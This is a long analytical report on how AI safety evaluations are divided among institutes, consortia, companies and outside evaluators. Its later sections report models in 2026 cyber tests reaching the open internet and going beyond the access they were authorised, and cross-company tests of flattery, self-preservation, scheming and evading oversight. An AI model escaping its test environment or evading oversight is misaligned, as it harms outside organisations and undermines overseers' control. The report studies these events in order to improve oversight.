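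This finding is partly circular. The study counts an institute as a lead if it directed a test or wrote its core method, annotation guides or measures, so an institute that builds the scoring tools is automatically a lead. This matters little here, because network documents also name as leads all the institutes that the study codes that way. Japan is a partial exception to the finding, since it co-led the multilingual test but Singapore ran the main tests and wrote the guide.

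The number of institutes running models points the other way:

| | Pilot | Multilingual test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes with a record | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Recorded as running models | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Leads | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Every institute that ran models in the pilot was a lead, but only two of the six that ran models in the agent test were. The leads' share of named contributors fell from 46% (21 of 46) in the multilingual report to 33% (23 of 70) in the agent report. These shares rely on the study's estimates of which names belong to which institute.

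Some of the growth may come from better reporting. The pilot report is a few pages long and names only its leads, whereas the agent report runs to more than 100 pages, with chapters written by individual members, so it has more room to mention who ran what. Three tests are also very few to draw a trend from.

Not every run had the same influence on the results. France and Korea ran variations of the leaks and fraud test, but Seah and colleagues left these runs out of the main safety findings and used them only for lessons about method. The published results of the multilingual test came from Singapore's runs, not from the reruns by Japan and Australia. In the agent test's cybersecurity strand, however, runs by the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office all went into the same analysis.

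The main results came from runs by three institutes in the pilot, two in the multilingual test (Singapore and the UK) and four in the agent test. This is a much less steady rise than the wider count of three, four and six. In the agent test, institutes shared this work only in the strand led by the UK, while Singapore alone produced the main results on leaks and fraud.

No institute controlled the whole agent test, though. Singapore has no recorded work in the cybersecurity strand, and the UK has none in the strand on leaks and fraud. Australia, Canada, Kenya and Korea worked on both. The study treats each test as one unit, which makes the two leads look as if they shared control of everything, when each had a great deal of control over its own strand.

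The leads built the tools but don't have exclusive use of them. Moonshot, Singapore's testing platform, and Inspect are both open source, so any member with enough computing power can run them without asking. The network found that using Inspect throughout the earlier cybersecurity strand saved time, because everyone could read the results in the same format. A common tool does give its builder one advantage, because any other member that wants to test something the tool can't handle has to persuade the builder to change it or do the programming itself.

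Members other than the leads also influenced the method. Singapore worked out the multilingual method with the rest of the network, and members discussed the harm categories and the labels. Australia and France proposed extra measures for the agent test, and the members agreed on which parts of the tools' code to translate. The reports don't describe a disagreement between a lead and another member in which one had to give way. Such a disagreement would show most clearly who had control. Without one, it's hard to say whether the leads were imposing their methods or doing work that nobody else wanted to do.

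The UK has since also become the network's coordinator. In a press release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised that "we'll lead from the front". A coordinator doesn't necessarily design the tests, but the UK's institute was already one of the two that had led in all three. No later test has been published, so it's too early to tell whether the new role has changed how members divide the work.

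### Did the judges work worst for the members with least power?

Adan and colleagues also suggest a possible drawback of leaving the scoring tools to the leads. In the agent test, the automated judges disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues note that the tools worked worst in the languages of the participants who had the least control over them, but don't claim that the lack of control caused the errors.

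The Kiswahili results fit the suggestion well. Kenya had no recorded model runs, and Model D, one of the two judges, disagreed with the Kiswahili reviewers on about 38% of fraud tasks and 45% of tasks on leaks. France ran its own tests and wrote an alternative set of instructions for the judge. In French, Model D disagreed with the reviewers on 14% of fraud tasks and 34% of tasks on leaks.

The Hindi results fit less well with the complaint that members with less power got worse tools. Model D did even worse in Hindi, with disagreement on 44% of fraud tasks and 52% of tasks on leaks, but Singapore contributed the Hindi chapter, and no institute had more control over that strand. India isn't a member of the network, so one could fairly object that Hindi speakers there had no control at all. That objection is about who belongs to the network, not about how tools differed among its members.

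Canada, which handled Farsi, had a role much like Kenya's. The judges disagreed with Canada's reviewers on 22% and 27% of tasks, each in the lower half of that judge's range across languages. If a member's lack of power were the main reason for bad scoring, the Farsi results should have been worse.

The multilingual test fits the suggestion worst. Japanese had the highest discrepancy rate, although Japan was a co-lead, and Kiswahili had one of the lowest. Besides Singapore, two members ran their own tests of the multilingual prompts, Japan in Japanese and Australia in Mandarin. Both languages had higher discrepancy rates than Farsi, French, Korean, Cantonese and Kiswahili, whose institutes have no recorded runs in that test. Seven languages are too few to conclude that power makes scoring worse, but they don't show that it improves scoring.

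The results in the agent test have simpler explanations. The developer of Model D claims support only for English, so mistakes in Hindi and Kiswahili are to be expected. Kenya's team also found that many tasks on leaks failed for technical reasons, such as missing files, and that some errors came from an agent answering in English instead of Kiswahili. Judges and people can easily disagree about how to label such failures.

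Who has authority could still affect whether anyone fixes the problem. Using an English-only judge for a test in nine languages was a design decision, and Kenya's staff were better placed than most to see its effects. To find out whether more control would have helped, an institute would need to adjust the judge for its own language and try both versions on the same answers. None of the three tests did this for Kiswahili.

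### Members with thin records

Seven of the 29 records list no role. All seven come from the pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on it identifies the institutes from the United States, the UK and Singapore as the ones that tested the model, and mentions "input from other Network Members". The other seven members therefore probably didn't run the tests, but their input could have been anything from a remark in a meeting to a substantial share of the planning. The wider network did discuss the preliminary findings.

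The records for the EU AI Office and the United States in the multilingual test are almost as thin. Both rest mainly on one sentence in the February summary, which names the US and the European Commission among members that gave "input and analysis" on cybersecurity. The full multilingual report lists the European Union as a participant, but by the study's count, none of its 46 contributors came from there. The report does not list the United States as a participant.

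Adan and colleagues grade the evidence for both records as low. Under their own rules, that grade is for institutes that a report doesn't name, and a role taken from a summary should be graded medium. The low grade is probably more sensible, because "input" is so vague, but it shows that the coders sometimes relied more on judgement than on the written rule.

The United States did not take part in the agent test, but the cybersecurity strand used a version of Cybench, and agents to go with it, that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had built. Cybench supplied 40 of the strand's 119 tasks, so about a third of them ran on US code. Leaving the United States out of a count of roles is defensible, because publishing code that others later use isn't the same as joining a test. But anyone relying on that count would wrongly conclude that the United States contributed nothing.

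An entry of "none recorded" may therefore mean only that the institute's work went unreported. It may also mean that the institute chose to do other work, as Japan plausibly did in the agent test, or that it wanted to run models but couldn't.

Kenya seems the most likely member to have lacked resources, given its income and the small number of people named. Adan and colleagues found a permanent team and a multi-year mandate at Kenya's institute, but no public record of dedicated computing. This doesn't show that Kenya asked to run models and couldn't. Running ten tasks on Singapore's platform alongside everyone else's was also efficient, and Kenya may have been happy to leave it to Singapore. Adan and colleagues plan to interview test participants about how the members negotiated their roles.

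## What membership rules and public records show about inactive members

The institute network has ten members and publishes long reports on its tests, so a reader can find some evidence of every member's work. For a consortium of several hundred organisations, a reader may have little more than the membership list, which doesn't show whether a firm sends engineers to every meeting or takes no part at all.

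Written rules help a little in judging inactive members, because they show what an organisation must do to join and remain a member. If the rules require very little, an inactive member may be doing everything it agreed to do.

### How organisations join the NIST consortium

NIST began recruiting members for the consortium in November 2023 with a notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal. The contributions it expected included expertise in fields such as AI measurement or economic analysis; models, data or products; infrastructure for the consortium's projects; and space for visiting researchers and conferences. NIST specified no amounts, so an economist's advice for one afternoon and a team's work for a year would both count as expertise.

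The consortium launched in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members, according to NIST. NIST's first member list (2024) includes Anthropic, Apple and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, but also Bank of America and Backpack Healthcare. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which belongs to the American trade union federation, is listed as a provisional member, so the published total included at least one organisation whose membership was apparently not yet final. By May 2026 the consortium had more than 280 members, including state and local governments (MeriTalk, 2026).

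To join, an organisation sends NIST a letter of interest, goes through NIST's screening and then signs an agreement. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, foreign organisations may apply but individuals may not, and there is no deadline.

NIST takes applicants with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis (NIST, 2026). This is simple and makes it hard to accuse NIST of favouritism, but it rewards speed rather than the size or value of what an applicant offers. An organisation that only wants its name on the list can write a complete letter as quickly as anyone else. NIST might screen out such an organisation, but the FAQs don't explain what the screeners look for.

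### What members sign

Most members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between a US federal laboratory and an outside partner. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act, which governs these contracts, lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and other resources but not pay the partner. Members therefore cover their own costs. A large company can easily afford to assign an employee to the consortium, but a small charity that employs the right expert may be unable to pay for the hours.

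NIST says it will give qualifying applicants a template of the agreement. Everyone else must rely mainly on NIST's descriptions of it, the most detailed of which is the FAQs. The FAQs mention no membership fee, minimum number of hours, vote for members or penalty for inactivity, though the agreement itself may contain any of these.

The FAQs do threaten members with "appropriate action", but for saying more in public about the consortium than the agreement allows, not for inactivity. Members may use one approved statement, which describes the member as collaborating with NIST to establish "a new measurement science" and adds that NIST doesn't evaluate or endorse commercial products. They may also repost NIST's own announcements, and they must send NIST any draft opinion piece for clearance.

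As a result, active and inactive members have to describe their membership in the same words. The rule stops companies from claiming credit for work they haven't done, but it also stops active members from telling anyone about their work.

NIST itself should know more, because each organisation must name in its agreement everyone who takes part, including people who help only informally or for a short time. The number of names is the most people a member could have contributed. The list doesn't show who did any work, however, since a person can be listed for years without attending a meeting.

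The naming rule can also make a willing member inactive. If a member's only named researcher leaves, the replacement can't take part until NIST returns a signed amendment. In July 2026 NIST was still sending every existing member an amendment about the consortium's new purpose, and it planned to handle staff changes after that. An outsider who saw the member miss several meetings could easily mistake a paperwork delay for a lack of interest.

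Under the published documents, NIST is in charge. It selects the members, has chosen the areas of work and controls what members announce. Members can presumably influence the drafts they work on, but the FAQs describe no procedure for overruling NIST or settling a disagreement among members.

### Two years with few public records

When NIST reorganised the consortium in May 2026, FedScoop observed that it had been unclear what the group was doing. NIST had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the 280 members was active.

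Members may have been inactive partly because the consortium itself had slowed down. In its July FAQs, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" the following month, and it described its group on chemical and biological security as restarting. If NIST had stopped organising work for a period, members had no meetings to attend, so their inactivity during that time is poor evidence about their willingness to contribute.

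Confidentiality may explain some of the rest. The Stevenson-Wydler Act allows agencies to withhold commercially sensitive results of joint research for up to five years. That could be a good reason to withhold a company's test results, but it's a weaker reason to withhold how often a group met or what it hoped to produce.

Members' own accounts add little evidence about which members are inactive. NIST collected statements from members when the consortium started, before there was much work to describe. Adobe, for example, said it was "honored to join". These statements show that companies wanted the public to know they had joined, but they don't help distinguish companies that went on to work hard from those that joined only for appearances. The limits on public statements make later accounts less likely, but NIST presents those limits as part of the amended agreement, so they may not explain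 the lack of accounts before 2026.

The reorganisation gave members another reason to become inactive. The consortium dropped "safety" from its name, and its aims now include promoting the use of American AI technology, according to NIST. Existing members didn't have to reapply, but they had to sign the amendment accepting the changes. An organisation that joined to work on safety might sign and then lose interest, or refuse to sign.

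NIST's FAQs don't give the number of signed amendments. That number would show how many of the 280 were still interested enough to complete some paperwork, which is weak evidence but more recent than a letter sent in 2023.

### The six task groups

Since May 2026 the consortium has had six task groups:

| Task group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Early drafts of standards, for private standards bodies to develop further |
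| Annotation for risks and validity | Tools for assessing AI's risks and effects, for use in NIST's ARIA programme |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identifying and ranking the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation |
| Bias and limitations of generative AI | Research with IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, on problems such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive information |
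| Documentation cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Exchanging methods of measurement and evaluation relevant to these fields |

Most of these groups will develop methods, drafts and templates. Their descriptions don't mention joint model testing like the institutes did. Members will therefore contribute mainly time and knowledge, which they can easily promise but which are hard to value in money.

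If each of 280 members joined just one group, the groups would average about 47 members. That is too many for everyone to help write a draft, though they can all comment on it, so some members will mostly read and listen even if all of them are keen.

It should be easier to check who contributed in some groups than in others. NIST could list contributors in a draft standard or template, since these documents are meant for outside readers. The group on chemical and biological security has more reason for secrecy because details of its methods could help an attacker, so a member that works only in that group may never have a public record of its work.

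### The Frontier Model Forum, the AI Verify Foundation and MLCommons

The Frontier Model Forum is far more selective. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Under the entry conditions announced at the launch, a member had to develop and deploy frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and show a commitment to their safety. It also had to be willing to take part in joint projects and support the Forum's operations. The condition about joint projects is closer to a duty to work than anything in NIST's FAQs, but willingness is hard to measure and the announcement didn't specify how much work was required.

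A company can support the Forum with money alone. In October 2023 the four founders and several philanthropic donors announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent research. A company that only gave to the fund would help pay for outside research but take no part in the Forum's own technical work. The announcement gave only a combined total, so it doesn't show how evenly the donors shared the cost. The Forum also publishes much of its technical writing under its own name, so readers can't tell who wrote what.

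The AI Verify Foundation, which develops open-source tools for testing AI, has clearer membership tiers. Singapore's government launched it in June 2023 and named seven premier members, about a tenth of the total, to set its strategic direction, along with more than 60 general members. The premier members were mostly large technology companies, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. At least one premier member did not hold its seat simply as a paying customer, because it was the Singaporean government agency that had set up the foundation.

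A general member's inactivity is easier to explain in this foundation. The premier members decide its direction and the tools are free to use, so a company may join mainly to hear about upcoming developments. It would be unfair to fault that company for not steering the foundation.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for benchmarks of computing speed, does more of its work in groups that produce a specific product. It published a trial version of a safety benchmark in April 2024 and the first full version, AILuminate, that December. The paper on the trial version has about a hundred named authors, and matching them to their employers gives a rough idea of who took part.

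MLCommons keeps part of the AILuminate test secret because developers could otherwise train their models on the questions. Even an active group may therefore have to leave some of its work unpublished. It can still publish who did the work, as the paper on the trial version did.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Large consortia have to find work for their members, but a body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has not yet decided who its members will be. The plan grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) described the proposal in July as a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms.

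On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. The report cited people familiar with the plan rather than a published charter.

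The three companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports don't specify any enforcement powers.

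ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes a slightly different role, in which the body would turn the three companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. The companies were still considering whether the body should also assess models itself.

Members would have to share more if the body ran tests than if it only wrote standards. Writing standards takes experts and meetings, while running tests also takes computing power and access to unreleased models, and the companies being tested are the obvious suppliers of both. In his July proposal, Hassabis expected substantial funding, mostly from industry, partly to pay for computing. The body would then have design authority, but its members would keep much of the infrastructure authority.

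The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA. A federal agency oversees FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. A brokerage that never attends a meeting still has to follow FINRA's rules. A voluntary body without government oversight couldn't compel a company to join, and a member that disliked a rule could leave.

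Meta seems likely to stay out. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the company argues that each developer should be responsible for its own products. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has also said that companies should solve safety problems themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects for a different reason. He accuses the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" and asks who gets to write the rules and take part. Since his complaint is about who controls a common body, offering Cohere a seat with a real vote might answer it.

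The better-sourced accounts describe the Standards Authority only as a plan, although one aggregator site has reported that it has already launched. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reviews what the leading companies had done by the start of December. It mentions new appeals for regulation and a White House accord, but not a new standards body. A short news article might omit a launch, but it would be odd to omit one by three of the companies it discusses.

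The accord is a separate arrangement. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September, each agreeing to improve its own controls. That is probably why Meta and Nvidia could sign it while opposing a common body. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary from AI Central, argues that the signatories promised only what they were already doing, with no deadlines and no consequences for breaking the promise. If so, signing is very weak evidence of how much effort a company intends to make.

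After a meeting in early December, the White House announced that the signatories would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet that quotes the statement. These deadlines weaken AI Central's complaint a little, since a company that already had everything in place wouldn't need until January to arrange it. They also let outsiders check whether a signatory has met a definite commitment, such as hiring an auditor by the end of December. Passive members of NIST's consortium have no comparable deadline.

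### Whether inactive members do harm

One criticism of large memberships is that they can give false assurance. People may assume that all the organisations on a list of 280 are active, and a customer or legislator may trust a company more because it is listed. NIST's approved statement could add to this impression, since it allows inactive members to describe themselves as collaborating. But the same statement says that NIST does not endorse products, and the FAQs show that NIST makes some effort to stop members from exaggerating. Showing harm would require evidence that people relied on a company's membership and were misled by it. Researchers have measured the effects of symbolic joining in older industry programmes, but the records of these AI consortia contain no such evidence.

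Inactive members might also slow decisions, depending on the voting rules. If a consortium of 280 needs half its members present for a valid vote and 150 never attend, the other 130 can't decide anything, even if they all attend. If the rules instead treat silence as consent, the 150 cause no delay. NIST's published documents describe no votes, so there is little reason to think inactive members slow decisions there.

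Paperwork is a more plausible cause of delay at NIST. The agency has to screen every applicant, send every existing member an amendment and correct mistakes. At an assumed two hours each, 280 amendments would take 560 hours, or 14 weeks of one person's full-time work. Because NIST planned to process staff changes after this round, an active member with a new researcher might have to wait while NIST followed up with inactive members. The FAQs are evidence that this queue exists, but they provide no basis for estimating how long it lasts.

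The claim that inactive members dilute standards is less convincing. A member that never comments on a draft can't ask anyone to weaken it. Members that bargain hard, or companies that a body badly wants to recruit, are more likely to dilute standards. If the Standards Authority softened a rule to bring Meta in, for example, Meta would have influenced the standard without being a member. A host could still lower its demands to keep its membership figures high, but the NIST documents don't show that this happened. The demands in the 2023 call and the 2026 FAQs are broadly similar, and neither document sets an amount.

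However, a large membership helps a consortium reach people. A hospital supplier that never attends a meeting may still read a draft standard and use it. If a consortium mainly produces standards, this use matters more than attendance, because a standard that only its writers follow isn't much use. NIST also encourages members to repost its announcements, which even members that do no technical work can do. Nobody has published figures on how many members read or adopt the consortium's work, which would be the best evidence for this argument.

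Inactive members may also become useful later. An organisation that has signed its agreement and named its people can join a task group faster than one that still has to pass NIST's screening. When NIST restarted its work on chemical and biological security, having specialists already under contract would have saved time, though the documents don't show whether any previously idle member came forward. Australia is a better example, from the institute network. It has no recorded role in the pilot but did a great deal in the agent test. The network might have lost that work if it had expelled members for being inactive in one exercise.

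Supporters of broad membership also often appeal to legitimacy, and Gomez's complaint about a cartel shows why. Rules written by three rich companies are easy to dismiss as self-serving. Adding 200 names would make the group look more representative, but it wouldn't answer his complaint if the same three companies still wrote all the rules. Legitimacy depends mainly on whether quiet members could have changed the result. A member that reads a draft, finds nothing wrong and stays silent lends it some support, as long as NIST or any other host would have listened to an objection.

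## Case reports from companies that test together or share an evaluator

None of the institutes in the network's joint tests had built the models they were testing. When AI companies test each other or use the same evaluator, the company that built the model is also a partner in the test. It may choose the questions, supply the computing power, pay the evaluator or approve the final report, so it is partly responsible for testing its own product.

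### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) describes OpenAI's tests, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic's half | OpenAI's half |
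|---|---|---|
| Models of the other company | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, evading oversight | Obeying the right instructions, jailbreaking, made-up facts, scheming |
| Who chose and ran the tests | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Each company tested the other's models through the public API, and each relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own models that would have blocked the tests. The models were already on sale, so a bad result couldn't delay a launch. In December 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had let the US and UK AI safety institutes test its o1 model before release, and the institutes gave the company their findings, according to NIST.

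Both companies used testing software they had built for their own models, and this affected the results. Anthropic's main set-up sent instructions for using tools as plain text instead of through OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors when using tools in about 6% of all transcripts, which Bowman and colleagues blame almost entirely on the set-up. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its software didn't support that model.

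In at least one of OpenAI's tests, using its own tools probably favored Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI's human testers had found manipulative conversations that worked on OpenAI's models, and the company replayed them to Claude. The Claude models resisted them well, but nobody had spent comparable effort looking for conversations that worked on Claude. Both companies warned against exact comparisons for reasons like these.

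The exercise was still useful for finding problems. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than it expected to help with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts. Each company also published results favorable to its competitor. For instance, Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models.

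The companies exchanged results before publication. Bowman and colleagues say this was meant to prevent major misunderstandings, but they don't list any changes that followed, so readers can't tell whether the exchange corrected mistakes, softened criticism or did neither.

Neither company led the exercise. Each designed its own tests and controlled the infrastructure for its own models, so each needed the other's cooperation to run its tests with the filters relaxed. This gave both a reason to keep the agreement even though no one enforced it. But because there was no lead to set common questions or scoring rules, the two sets of results don't combine into one. OpenAI concluded that more standard testing software would make another round easier, and suggested that bodies such as the US and UK institutes were well placed to help. A third party would then do some of the work that Singapore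 did for the institute network.

### From two companies to six

A full exchange between two companies takes two sets of tests. If every company tests every other, *n* companies need *n*(*n* − 1) sets, or 6 for three companies and 30 for the six that signed the White House accord. Bowman and colleagues found that working with even one other company took a lot of logistical work, and they expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They think companies can reach more testers by publishing their test materials for anyone to use.

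Six companies could save work by forming a ring in which each tests only the next one, which would take only six sets of tests. But reciprocity would be weaker. Suppose A tests B, B tests C, and so on until the last company tests A. If A does a careless job on B, B can't respond by doing a careless job on A, because B is testing C. B could refuse to let A test it again, but that would only spare A the work. Someone would have to check that all six were doing their part, which is much like the role of a lead.

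Free riding is also easier in a larger group. In a pair, a company that accepts tests but runs none is easy to spot, and its partner can stop testing it. In a group of six, it could contribute little and still read everyone's published findings, which the others couldn't easily withhold from it. OpenAI and Anthropic were willing partners with large research teams, so their experience is a poor guide to what a small or reluctant company would do. Laboratory experiments on reciprocity, in which researchers can vary the size of the group, are better evidence on that question.

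### Responsibility for the 2026 testing incidents

Three competing companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, shared an evaluator called Irregular, which builds simulated computer networks for testing how well AI models can hack. In 2026, models from all three companies reached the open internet during some of these tests and gained access to outside organisations' systems. The companies and Irregular agree that this shouldn't have happened, but they describe the responsibility for it differently.

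Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. After OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on 21 July, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its past test runs on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and by 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to reach the three affected organisations, but at first it could contact only two, neither of which had noticed anything.

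OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told it on 29 July about a similar incident with OpenAI's models. Anthropic had notified Irregular two days earlier, so Anthropic's search probably helped its competitor learn of the problem. Sharing an evaluator had exposed several companies to the same fault, but it also let the others benefit from one company's search.

| | Configuration | Monitoring | Notification | Repair |
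|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular | Both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly | Anthropic contacted Irregular and the affected organisations | Anthropic treats the fixes as its own responsibility |
| OpenAI | A misconfiguration in Irregular's testing environment | OpenAI plans to set clearer expectations for outside tests | Irregular told OpenAI; the account doesn't name who told the affected parties | Irregular fixed the environment; OpenAI is reviewing its own rules |
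| Irregular | Internet access left available by mistake, and a missed check on a company name | More manual review and better tools | Affected parties received notice, but the sender is unclear | New safeguards and a planned guide to good practice |

Irregular's positions in the last row come from its own post and an interview with its co-founder Omer Nevo in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*.

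Meta blamed Irregular most directly. Its spokesperson attributed the access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN (quoted in Willison, 2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) credited Meta with sharing its preliminary findings but also raised the risk of running unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Because of that risk, a developer shares responsibility for a connection its contractor leaves open if it supplied a model with fewer safeguards than usual and didn't check where it would run.

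Anthropic told its model that there was no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment had it. As with the faulty translations in the institutes' agent test, each organisation had prepared part of the test, and nobody had checked that the parts matched. Checking the connection before the test would probably have taken much less work than the search afterwards.

The problem was hard to find later because Anthropic's three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs. Reviewers who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. For a 50% chance, they would have had to read about 15,400. Calcalist reports that Irregular often gets just 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. If each transcript took ten minutes to read, 3,000 transcripts would take 500 hours, so about 21 people would have to work eight hours a day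 for three days.

Irregular also argued that existing monitoring tools raise too many false alarms, because a hacking test is full of behaviour that looks like an attack. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec replied that this was the job Irregular was supposed to be doing, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Elze's objection is strongest for tests that were supposed to be sealed off, because any outbound traffic from them is a warning sign, whether or not it looks like an attack.

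A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute allows a rough comparison. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and some went beyond what it had authorised. According to OpenAI, the institute started the test on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the problem. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for roughly three months. Running the environment and the monitoring itself may have helped the UK institute detect the problem sooner, but it also knew the models were online and so had more reason to watch them.

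The accounts of the Irregular incidents differ most clearly on how many there were. Anthropic reports three incidents in three different fictional scenarios. According to The Record, Irregular said the public disclosures came from a single scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with the same cause are still separate incidents. The number of scenarios also affects the repair, because disabling a single scenario would solve the immediate problem, whereas three would require Irregular to check its environments more widely.

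Irregular has not published a total. It lists Google as a customer, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, but that does not show that a Google model was involved. The Record names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as having disclosed incidents.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces most of the problems to controls on internet access, but argues that realistic tests sometimes need that access. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* quotes the company's admission that the access was unintentional and its case for allowing access in some tests. The two positions are compatible if the developer and evaluator agree beforehand which tests have access. Woodward criticised the post for giving no dates and not naming the people responsible for the repairs, which leaves outsiders with little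 to check.

Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to supervise outside testing more closely. This should make the tests safer, but it also gives the companies more say over the evaluators who are supposed to judge their models.

### AEF-1 and the embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published a standard for their work, AEF-1, in December 2025. It covers evaluators' access to the model and relevant information about it, and their resources, including the time, staff and computing needed for the work. It also covers analytic autonomy, which is evaluators' freedom to choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions, and transparency to readers about the terms on which they worked. Staff at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

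An arrangement can do well on some of these points and badly on others. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR disclosed this at the top of its report, which made the arrangement more transparent but did not make METR more independent.

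On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's new pledge to embed outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. An embedded evaluator can follow training and talk to staff, so may find problems that a test of the finished model would miss.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic later gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk team. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of evaluator, with only METR at the top so far. An evaluator described as "embedded" may therefore have less access than METR.

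OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal messaging and can speak only to certain staff. None is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

| Evaluator | Agreed work | Terms of publication |
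|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic can't block publication, but can request limited redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Anthropic must give permission |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
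| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR, the fourth evaluator at OpenAI, is looking for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

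OpenAI presents the agreements as carrying out its commitments under the White House accord. They may well, since the accord calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator but not for one with an employee's access. Short pilots could help OpenAI and the evaluators work out rules for a longer arrangement. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and with broader access. But by late November, OpenAI had not provided the employee-level access that Altman promised.

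Companies' treatment of their own staff affects what embedded evaluators can learn, because employees who fear for their jobs may tell an evaluator less than the agreement allows. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account.

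### Money, access and publication

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it free access to their models. This keeps METR from depending on fees, though it still needs the access, which the companies can withdraw. OpenAI is providing Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power for their tests.

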